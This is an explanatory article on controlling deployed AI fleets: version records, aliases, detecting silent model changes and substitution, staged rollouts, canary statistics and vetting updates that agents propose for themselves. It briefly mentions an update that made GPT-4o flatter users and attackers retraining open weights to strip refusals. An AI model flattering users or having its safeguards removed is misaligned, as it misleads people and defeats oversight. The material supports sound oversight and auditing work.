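# Updating, rolling back and restoring deployed AI fleets

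## What it means to update, roll back or restore an AI fleet

In June 2026 the American robotaxi company Waymo installed corrected driving software on every car it owns that can operate without a driver. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists 3,871 affected driving systems and says the update ran from 16 to 29 June.

Companies that run AI systems now routinely keep many copies of the same software in cars, in robots or on servers, and change all the copies from one place. A company can repair thousands of machines in two weeks this way, but it can also break them in that time or much less. Controlling a fleet therefore means knowing what software it runs, changing that software carefully, and being able to undo the changes.

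### The basic terms

A *fleet* is a set of deployed copies of an AI system that one party can update together. Waymo's cars are a fleet, and so are the servers on which OpenAI runs ChatGPT. Copies that nobody can update together are not a fleet, even if they are identical.

A *version* is the full set of parts that determines a system's behaviour: the model weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training), the prompts (standing instructions in plain language), and the settings, filters, tools, maps and serving software around them. Two cars with the same neural network but different maps run different versions. The same is true of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, when they share a model but differ in other parts. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats an agent's behaviour as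 produced jointly by its programs, configuration and tool interfaces, so a new prompt alone can disrupt behaviour that developers had already tested and accepted.

An *over-the-air update* reaches a device through a network, without a visit to a workshop. For example, a car can download new braking software in its owner's garage.

When something goes wrong, an operator can act without changing the deployed version. A *halt* stops a system or a whole fleet. Waymo halted its San Francisco service during a storm in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A *scope restriction* keeps the system running but bars it from certain places, tasks or users. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed one on 11 November 2026, when it banned Waymo's cars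 from the state's freeways. Waymo also limited freeway driving in its other markets (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California's rules also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars for as long as an incident lasts, and any car already inside must leave (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

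Two further responses change which version the fleet runs. *Rollback* returns a fleet to a version it ran before, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. *Fixing forward* leaves the faulty version in place until a corrected new one replaces it. Waymo did this in November 2025 for cars that drove off too early from stopped school buses, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

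Real responses often combine these. In spring 2026 Waymo found that on faster roads its software might slow a car down and then drive it into standing water. The company tightened the weather limits on where and when its cars could operate, which is a scope restriction. It also changed their maps, which counts as a new version under the definition above. All affected cars had both changes by 20 April. *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the final remedy as still under development.

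*Restoration* means rebuilding a system or its stored data from a saved copy. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a tool that does this for an agent's long-term memory. The tool records every change in an append-only log and saves numbered snapshots of the whole memory. A user can ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier point, and from then on the agent reads only what the memory held at that point. Restoration needs a separate name from rollback because it can leave the underlying model unchanged.

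A *recall* is a legal procedure for correcting a safety defect, and for software it may consist only of an update. Waymo's June repair was a recall in this sense. Waymo finished updating the cars on 29 June and filed its report on 2 July. It owned every affected car, so it had no outside owners or dealers to notify. The European Union's AI Act defines the term differently. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. On a plain reading, an update that leaves the system running would not qualify. The Act uses "withdrawal" for keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market.

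### Three kinds of fleet

How much an operator can revert depends on where the copies sit and what they have done in the meantime.

In vehicles and robots, the software sits inside the machine. To roll back, each machine must reinstall the older software, which it can do only if it still holds the old copy or can fetch it, and if that software suits its hardware. UN Regulation 156, an international rule on vehicle software, requires a vehicle that takes over-the-air updates to be able to restore its previous version when an update fails, as Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained in a slide presentation. A failed update ordinarily means one that does not install properly. If an update installs properly but the vehicle then drives badly, somebody has to notice the bad driving before anyone can order a rollback. Rollback also restores only the software, so a car that stopped in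 a lane may still be there afterwards with a passenger inside.

Models that a company serves from its own computers are much easier to revert. Users hold no copy, and the company decides which version answers each request, so it can return everyone to an older version by redirecting traffic, provided it has kept that version complete. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists other tools for developers of the most capable models, most of them gentler: blocking certain users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs or removing features, forbidding high-stakes uses and, at the extreme, shutting the model down. Reverting may not solve a problem, because the older version's behavior is known only in the respects that somebody has checked. If nobody can tell whether reverting would help, the paper's option of full removal from the market allows for pulling earlier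 versions too.

Even here, the host cannot take back an answer that a user has already acted on. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a shutdown can also break products that customers have built on a model's abilities, and in some industries may lead to deaths. They recommend that developers arrange fallbacks in advance.

Agents that keep a memory and act on outside systems are the hardest case. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on such systems, distinguishes between reverting the agent's internal state, such as a stored fact, reverting a half-finished task, and reverting an effect in the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. Reverting one of these does not ensure that the others are reverted.

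*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) shows this with a worked example. A temporary network fault leads an agent to record in its memory, wrongly, that a database has crashed. Because of that note, the agent shuts down the container, the isolated software package in which the database runs. Engineers restore the container and its data, but when the agent restarts, it reads the note and shuts the database down again. The paper's remedy is to delete the false note, and everything the agent inferred from it, whenever engineers restore the data. Although the example is constructed, any agent that reads its old notes before acting could repeat an error in this way.

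Even a perfect repair of an agent's memory does not reverse the agent's effects on the outside world. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) presents a method that traces which later steps depended on a bad memory and reruns only those, but the paper states that the method cannot undo irreversible effects outside the agent. Operators can compensate for some of these effects, for example by refunding a wrong charge, but not for others. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) concludes that operators should identify the irreversible actions before they switch a new version on, and put stricter controls on those. Its list of what a complete recovery package may contain shows how much of an agent lies outside the model: the previous configuration, information on whether the old software can read the new memory format, the versions of tools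 and interfaces, the switches that turn features on and off, the routing of requests, and any steps for converting data back.

Few published systems come close to this. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of the 435 works it reviewed, about 6 percent. Even fewer had mechanisms for outside effects. The count covers research literature, so companies may have built more than they have described.

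Agents also complicate updates, because an update can arrive when they are halfway through a long task. According to Ge and colleagues, when the AI company Anthropic built the research feature of its Claude model, which uses several agents to search in parallel, it ran the old and new versions side by side and moved traffic across gradually so that work in progress could finish. The fleet therefore has two versions for a while, and anyone reporting a fault has to specify which one it concerns.

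### Why a fleet differs from a single machine

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said this happened because its driving software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company had logged five events in Phoenix on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones.

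We should expect clusters like these from shared software. Suppose a confusing row of cones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misleading a driver, and seven drivers meet it. If they err independently, the chance that all seven go wrong is 10⁻²¹, so in practice it never happens. If the seven are copies of one program and the cones look the same to each, they all succeed or fail together, and the chance that all seven go wrong is still one in a thousand. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but the copies make their errors at once. Real cars approach at different angles and in different traffic, so an actual fleet lies somewhere between these extremes, but an excellent safety record averaged over many miles can still hide a fault that will affect cars everywhere on the same day.

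Copies can also fail together because they share some other dependency. On the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, operated by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped at about the same time in Wuhan. Some passengers were stuck inside for up to 90 minutes, a few because the doors would not open and others because they were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), an Oddity Central article that relays information from the city's traffic police, gives no established cause. A bad release, a lost network connection or a failed central server could have caused the stoppage. Whatever the cause, the episode suggests that stopping everything is not always the safe choice for machines in traffic.

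The same uniformity helps with repair, because one car's mistake is evidence about how the others would behave, and the same correction works for all of them. After the May events, Waymo restricted freeway driving. It began installing the corrected software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June, four days before the last car received its update. A maker of ordinary cars would have had to write to thousands of owners and rely on them to bring their cars in.

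A remedy can reach every car without ending the problem, though. The California DMV banned Waymo from freeways that November, less than five months after the June repair, after three cars had entered a closure on Highway 101. According to Paoletto's report, the DMV cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". The later incursions may have had a different cause, but cars were still entering construction zones after the repair.

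### Why nobody can recall published weights

Updating, rolling back or restoring a fleet requires that somebody still controls the copies. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download gives up that control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, defines control as including the ability to adjust or halt a system that acts in unwanted ways. The developer can do neither to a copy on someone else's computer. Existing copies keep working even if the developer takes down the download page, and if it publishes a corrected model, each holder decides whether to use it.

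OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanied its open-weight models, warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass their safety refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, finds that they "cannot be recalled" after release. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable for such models, and they advise developers of the most capable models to keep control of access.

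The copies of a published model are many fleets with many operators. A hospital group that runs an open model on its own servers can update, restrict or roll back its own copies as well as any AI company can, and nobody else can force a new version on it. But no one can correct all the copies at once, which matters more as open models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that a host can restrict this year may soon exist in open models, where no one can restrict it in every copy.

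### The order of the tasks

An operator that keeps control first records each version, because it can't return to one it has no record of. It then releases the new version, preferably to a small share of the fleet before the rest, and monitors the results. If trouble appears, it has to decide whether to halt, restrict, roll back or fix forward. To go back, it reverts the software and, if data or memory have also changed, restores saved copies without reintroducing old faults. It must then verify that the remedy worked. Eventually it retires old versions, and it can't return to any that it deletes. Throughout, it has to comply with laws that in some industries govern every significant change. All these tasks also raise the question of who has authority to decide. In November 2026, for example, a state agency and Waymo were both deciding where the company's cars could drive, and passengers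 had no say in the matter.

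## Recording exactly which version is running

An operator that wants to go back to last month's version, or to find out why a robot misbehaved last Tuesday, needs a *release record*, which lists every part of the version exactly enough for somebody else to rebuild it. The record needs more than the weights, because many other things alter a model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) lists further training, edits to the system prompt, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money), new low-level software and a different set of processors. Three times in 2025, for example, users of the social network X got a version of the Grok model with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

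### A sample record

In a hypothetical fleet of hospital delivery robots, staff type requests, a language model plans each errand, and the robot navigates with a stored map. The fleet's record for one release might look like this.

| Part | Sample entry | Why it belongs in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash 9f3c…e1; 16-bit precision | A file can change while its name stays the same |
| System prompt | Prompt 41, full text and hash | One added sentence can change how the robot ranks errands |
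| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2; top-p 0.95; no repetition penalty | These control how much chance enters each answer |
| Filters | Request classifier 3.2, blocks above 0.80 | A lower threshold blocks more legitimate requests |
| Tools | Lift interface 5; door interface 2 | The model may send commands in a format the lift no longer accepts |
| Memory format | Format 7; can also read 6 | Older software may be unable to read newer notes |
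| Map | Building map of 2 November 2026 | The robot plans its routes from it |
| Serving software | Server 1.14; compiler 2.8 with its settings | It carries out the calculations that pick each word |
| Hardware | Processor model and number per server | Different chips round numbers differently |
| Routing | All requests to server group B | Groups may have different settings |

A *hash* is a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so two engineers can check that they have the same weights by comparing hashes instead of billions of numbers. The operator also has to keep the file, because it can't be recreated from the hash. *Temperature* controls how often the model picks a next token (a word or piece of a word) other than the most likely one, and *top-p* limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add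 up to at least a given total.

Suppose a robot takes medicine to the old address of a pharmacy that moved in October. An engineer rebuilds the recorded release and repeats the request. If the robot makes the same mistake, the engineer can swap one part at a time, and if a newer map fixes the problem, the engineer has found the cause. Without the record, the engineer might test a robot with a different prompt and a corrected map, see no error, and close the case without finding the cause.

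Even a perfect rebuild may not give the same answer every time. Sampling involves chance, and Chauvin and colleagues point out that the calculation also varies slightly with the processor that runs it and the other requests the server handles in the same batch. An engineer can expect to reproduce how often the fault occurs, but may need many attempts to see it once. Operators should therefore also log what happened at the time. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging a fixed model identifier with every decision an agent makes in an industrial plant. The log also holds the proposed action, the information the agent retrieved, the result from the program that checks the proposal, and the outcome.

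Anthropic learned the value of such logs from Claude's research feature. Ge and colleagues recount that users complained the feature missed easily found information, and the team could not tell whether the queries, the choice of sources or the tools were at fault. The team found the causes after it began tracing each step of the feature's work.

In a fleet, the log also has to record which copy ran which release, and when. Vehicle regulation uses a software identification number for part of this.

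### Fixed names and moving names

Customers of a hosted model normally see none of this. They put a model name in each request, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. A *fixed name* always refers to the same model, while a *moving name*, or alias, refers to whichever model the provider currently assigns to it.

Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each full model name will keep the same weights for as long as the name exists. These names have carried no date since the 4.6 generation of Claude, so customers sometimes mistake a name like claude-sonnet-4-6 for an alias that moves to newer releases. Some earlier models do have such aliases. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the latest dated release of that model. According to *The next generation of Claude Models*, in 2025 Anthropic usually moved these aliases within a week of a release and advised customers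 to use dated names in their products.

Google says only that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". Its "latest" names switch to a new model at every release, after two weeks' notice by email. On 19 May 2026, Google switched gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), an outside archive of Google's changelog. OpenAI released a similar name, chat-latest, on 28 May and changed the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, according to its *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI also changed its rule for choosing the model. In June the name pointed to the newest of ChatGPT's "Instant" models, and by August it pointed to the newest model for Plus and Pro subscribers. For products, OpenAI recommends its other models instead of chat-latest.

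A shop that ran its returns assistant on chat-latest would thus have had its model replaced three times in less than five months. It would automatically have received every improvement and every *regression*, meaning something that worked in the old version but fails in the new one. It would also have had to retest on dates that OpenAI chose. If a replacement had broken the assistant, the shop could have gone back only if OpenAI still offered the earlier model under another name.

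With a fixed name, the shop chooses the date of the change and can test beforehand. But it has to do the work of moving, misses improvements until it does, and must move anyway when the provider retires the model, usually after a notice period. For anything customers depend on, the fixed name is the better choice, because a planned move causes less trouble than an unplanned one.

### When the weights stay the same and the output changes

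A fixed model name specifies less of the system than the release record above. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can all change while the weights stay the same, and that such a change is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. One model name may therefore cover several successive versions, as defined here.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. On September 25, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, but it didn't change their names. Any image test results from before the fix were for a version no longer in use, and OpenAI advised customers to rerun those tests.

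Anthropic had a much longer episode in August and September 2025, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Three separate faults in the systems that serve Claude overlapped for part of that time. Anthropic had not deliberately changed the models, and it stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) of one million tokens. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of work across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong group, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some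 had many, because the router tended to keep sending a user to the same server. The share was far lower on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 percent on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and completed the rollout on its own platforms and Vertex AI on 16 September, but the rollout on Bedrock was not yet complete.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced a second fault, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer, so a reply to an English question might include a Thai greeting, or generated code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

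The third fault was an existing bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. When Claude writes, the server computes a probability for each possible next token, sets aside the unlikely ones and draws from the rest. On TPUs this work is spread over several chips, and some steps ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. The steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the draw. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it deployed new code that fixed the mismatch, and it removed the workaround. The workaround had also been masking the compiler bug, which made a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes return completely wrong results, though only for some batch sizes and model configurations.

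Engineers call this a *latent fault*, one that is already installed but does no harm until something triggers it. Here the trigger was the removal of the workaround. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September after user reports consistent with the bug, and Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there. It then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

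Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual ones, and Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, spot checks and release to a *canary*, a small first share of the fleet. The benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8 percent of the requests in a 1,000-question test go to a bad server, eight answers are at risk, but the score of a model that normally gets 90 percent right varies by about nine or ten questions between tests through chance alone.

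Anthropic's privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. And Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's load-balancing change.

A better record might have shortened the search. If the system records the server group, software build and chip type for each request, engineers can sort complaints by those fields without reading what users wrote. The routing fault would then have appeared as a cluster of complaints from one group of servers. In response to the incident, Anthropic announced more sensitive tests, continuous tests on the live service and better tools for tracing users' complaints. Its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025),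 marked the incident resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault.

### How outsiders detect a change

Outside researchers have tried to measure how often services change while keeping the same name. A 2022 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, done before large language models were in wide use, found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services it tested. A later project ran a set of benchmarks on five language models four times a day, but its author gave up after 40 days because the runs cost five dollars a day.

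*Log Probability Tracking* brought the cost of hourly checks on one model down to about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token back, along with the *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These values vary between requests, so the test compares the averages of two successive batches of 24 readings. The researchers followed 189 endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which customers might have expected to stay the same, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked some of the providers, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The changes are only suspected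 because no provider confirmed one and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

It also needs log probabilities, but only 23 percent of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. OpenAI does not offer them for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship model.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do without them. The researchers look for prompts to which a model, at temperature zero, responds sometimes with one token and sometimes with another, and they resend those prompts every day. If the model has changed even slightly, one of the two tokens tends to disappear from the responses. This works because a model gives each possible next token a score, and if two scores differ by δ, the odds between the tokens at temperature T are e^(δ/T) to 1. Tied scores give even odds at any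 temperature, but at a very low temperature even a small gap makes one token almost certain: with δ = 0.01 and T = 0.001, the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

Three answers to one such prompt are weak evidence, because when two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases. The researchers therefore used five prompts where they could, and counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days. In 23 days they found persistent changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. A public notice explains one of them. On 29 January the provider Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different, larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who hadn't read the notice kept requesting the old model by name and got the new one. The rate of change is higher than in the 2025 study, but the endpoints and thresholds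 were different, so this is not evidence that providers now change their models more often.

Models served under the same name can also behave differently on the same day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that stability differs greatly between providers of the same named model, and within single providers.

These tests compare a service with its own past, so they can't reveal that it ran the wrong model from the start. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines *model substitution*, in which a provider bills for one model and secretly uses another. A dishonest provider may use the right model only for questions it recognises as tests, or mix the two models' answers. For open-weight models, an auditor can run a private copy for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt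 from the service and many from the private copy, then finds where the service's answer ranks among the others. If both run the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly.

Honest providers also differ in their temperatures, penalties for repetition and default prompts, and a strict test may accuse them wrongly. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this. The auditor runs each answer through a private copy of the advertised model and computes

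z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

where sₜ measures how surprising token t is to the model, Hₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. The auditor first finds the one temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero on balance, which absorbs most of the honest differences, and then counts the answers that still score above 3.

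With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the method wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a provider used a substitute model for one answer in ten, the method detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings. It failed badly in one case, when Qwen3.6-27B replaced its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, and the answers came from the developer's own platform at default settings. There it almost never detected the substitution of one answer in ten, and it detected the substitution of one in four only 7 percent of the time. When another provider served the same older model, the detection rate for one in ten was 69 percent. An older release is a likely substitute, so a clean result from this test is weak evidence of honesty.

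### Comparing two versions case by case

An operator with good records can run the old and new versions on the same cases before a release. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 920.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Total** | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

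The new version repairs 50 failures and breaks 30 cases that used to work. The average shows only the difference, a gain of 20. The two scores would be the same if the new version had broken nothing and repaired 20, or if it had broken 80 and repaired all 100. So the averages alone show only that the number of regressions is between 0 and 80.

The 30 new failures matter more than 30 old ones, because customers have already worked around many of the old failures but rely on what works. If the cases are typical of a service that handles a million requests a day, 30,000 requests a day that would have succeeded before will fail. The new failures may also be concentrated in one kind of task. If all 30 involved pedestrians at night, that would be a reason to stop the release of a robotaxi's software, whereas 30 errors scattered over unrelated tasks would be a nuisance.

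Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its result on that question will often change between runs, which can look like a gain or a loss. Running the old version twice shows how often this happens. If 25 cases flip from right to wrong between two runs of identical software, then 30 losses in the new version are hardly alarming, and repeated runs of those 30 will show which ones really broke. Chance could also explain the overall gain, in which 50 cases improved and 30 got worse. If each of those 80 cases had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 100, so the improvement is probably real.

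Developers can reduce regressions during training by adding examples that resemble the lost cases, or by penalising the new model for departing from the old one's correct answers. They should leave out the old model's wrong answers, or the new model will learn to repeat them and may lose some of the 50 gains. They also need new cases for the next comparison, because a model trained on the test cases will do well on them whether or not it has improved. If the losses all fall in one kind of task, the operator can keep the old version for that task, but must then run two versions.

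Vyas and colleagues recommend that plant operators save real faults as test scenarios and replay all of them at every update. An independent checker then decides whether the agent's proposed action is acceptable. Comparing its wording with the old answer would be a poor test, since a new model may propose the same valve setting in different words. They also advise operators to keep the output format constant, because they expect a new model to break the format more often than to reason worse, and software can detect a broken format. They offer this as good practice and give no figures for how many regressions it prevents.

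## Releasing an update in stages

Testing on saved cases shows how a new version handles situations that have already come up. To see how it handles others, an operator has to run it on real work, and a staged rollout limits how much of the fleet runs it at any time. The version usually goes through offline tests, shadow running, a canary and a few larger stages, and the operator checks the results before each step.

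### From offline tests to the whole fleet

Offline tests come first because a failure there hurts nobody. The operator freezes the new version so that it doesn't change between testing and release, then runs it on saved cases, in simulation and with deliberately damaged input. These tests mostly find the kinds of failure their designers thought of.

In *shadow running*, the new version receives the same live input as the old one and computes what it would do, but only the old version acts. For example, a delivery robot's new software might plan a route while the old software drives, and engineers would compare the two routes afterwards.

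Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested staged updates on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They built faults into some of the new skill modules and tested the modules first in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and then in shadow mode. Of the regressions these two steps found, 40 percent appeared only in shadow mode, though the share may differ in a real fleet because the researchers chose the faults. The sandbox missed every case in which a module retried an action too often, because that fault appeared only under the timing of live input. When the researchers skipped all checks and installed every module at once, 60 percent of the activations in the last round were unsafe, compared with none under the full procedure. The arm completed 73 percent of its tasks without the checks and 67 percent with them, a difference that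 could be due to chance.

Shadow running can't show what would follow from the new version's choices, however long it lasts. If a robot's new software would have turned left but the old software turns right, the sensors record only the right-hand corridor. Similarly, chat users reply only to the old version's answers. Shadow running also roughly doubles the computing work, and a shadow agent needs simulated tools so that it doesn't send real emails or payments.

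The new version first acts in the canary, whose members should resemble the rest of the fleet in hardware, location and workload. A similar group should stay on the old version for comparison. Otherwise, engineers might blame the update for problems caused by a week of heavy rain. For agents, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests also giving the canary fewer tools, a cap on tool calls or a smaller budget. It also bars the agent from changing itself during the canary, because any change would leave engineers watching an untested version.

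The update then goes to larger shares of the fleet, perhaps 10 percent and then half, with a wait at each stage so that faults have time to appear. The operator should write down how long each stage will last, which results will stop the release and who may stop it. This should be done before the canary starts, because people who have worked on an update for months and promised a launch date can usually find a reason to excuse a bad result.

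In *Statement 36*, its guidance for agencies that run AI systems, the Australian government says software should automatically return the system to the last stable version after any failure that the agency has defined in advance as critical, and people should decide what to do about other failures. For a fleet of hospital delivery robots, a blocked fire exit might count as critical, while an engineer would decide how to handle a small rise in late deliveries. Automatic rollback needs its own tests, because it restored safe operation in only about 80 percent of attempts in the robot-arm simulation.

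### How long a canary has to run

Suppose a new version causes a certain fault r times per mile on average, and the canary drives E miles. If the faults are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rE). To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the operator needs e^(−rE) = 0.05, so rE = ln 20, or about 3, and the canary must drive about 3/r miles.

Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 drives 100 miles a day, and a fault occurs once per 100,000 miles. The operator needs 300,000 miles of driving to be 95 percent sure of seeing the fault. Suppose also that the response takes 14 days, from the first event until the last car is safe.

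| Share of fleet on the new version | Miles per day | Days for a 95% chance of seeing the fault | Further events expected during the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (30 cars) | 3,000 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 10% (300 cars) | 30,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 100% (3,000 cars) | 300,000 | 1 | 42 |

The canary mainly limits the harm between the first event and the end of the response, because few cars are running the faulty version while engineers work out what happened. Staging does not prevent the first event, which happens after 100,000 miles on average. A fleet of 30 cars drives that far in about a month, and a fleet of 3,000 does so in eight hours.

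A faster response also limits this harm. If the company could revert the full fleet within a day, it would expect 3 further events instead of 42. The host of an online model can redirect traffic in minutes, so it has less need for a tiny canary than a carmaker does.

Few companies would wait 100 days for each update, and larger stages shorten the wait. A week at 1 percent followed by a week at 10 percent covers 231,000 miles and gives a 90 percent chance of seeing the fault before the version reaches the rest of the fleet. If the company stops expanding the release at the first event, it can expect about four more at most. The first week alone covers only 21,000 miles, and a canary that short would miss this fault 81 percent of the time.

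Online services accumulate exposure faster. With a million requests a day, a 1 percent canary handles 10,000, so it needs about seven hours to reveal a fault that affects one request in 1,000. But r must be the rate at which somebody *notices* the fault. If users report only one bad answer in 20, the canary needs 60,000 requests, or six days. Someone also has to distinguish the reports from the usual complaints, which took Anthropic weeks in August 2025.

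### Looking at the results every day

Many faults also occur in the old version, so a single fault is little evidence that the new version is worse. The usual statistical test, run once at a planned time, raises a false alarm for no more than 5 percent of harmless updates. If an engineer repeats the test at five evenly spaced points and halts the update at the first alarm, the chance of halting a harmless update rises to about 14 percent. With 20 tests, it is about 25 percent.

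A false alarm causes an unnecessary rollback. Checking every morning and expanding the release on the first good day is more dangerous, because it gives a bad version many chances to pass.

A *sequential test* allows for repeated looks. Suppose the old version has one event per 100,000 miles, and the operator wants to know whether an update has tripled that rate. After k events in m hundred thousand miles, the operator computes

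S = 3ᵏ · e^(−2m)

S is the probability of the canary's record if the rate has tripled, divided by its probability if the rate has not changed. S starts at 1, triples with each event and shrinks with every mile without one. If the update has not raised the rate, the chance that S will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks. The operator can therefore stop the release as soon as S reaches 20.

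Raising the alarm takes five events after 100,000 miles and nine after 300,000. A single test planned for 300,000 miles would raise it at seven, so being able to check at any time requires two more events at that point. The same score can also clear an update. S falls to 1/20 after 150,000 miles without an event, and a version that had tripled the rate would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever scoring that low.

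For very serious events, the operator can use a fixed limit, such as stopping the release after any collision that injures someone. This limit needs no statistics, but it will sometimes stop a good update.

### When agents propose their own updates

An agent that writes its own updates creates a similar problem, since every proposal is another chance for a harmful one to pass. If each harmful update has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is 64 percent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, from November 2026, sets one error limit for the whole series of updates. Update number j gets a share of the permitted error proportional to 1/j². Those shares have a finite sum, so the chance of ever accepting a harmful update can stay below 5 percent however many the agent proposes.

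The paper tests this with random numbers, not real agents. Each simulated campaign contained ten proposed updates, each equally likely to be helpful or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, a helpful update raised the main score by 0.25 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. An update passed if it showed, with statistical confidence, a gain of at least 0.05 and no large loss in a second skill. In the worst condition, the evaluator (the program that scores the updates) overrated each one by 0.25, so a harmful update appeared to raise the score by 0.15.

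A rule that relied on this evaluator accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. About three of the 3,000 campaigns should contain no harmful update by chance, so the rule failed in practically every campaign where it could. The result was the same with 5,000 test cases per measurement and with 80,000, because adding cases only makes the measurement of the wrong score more precise.

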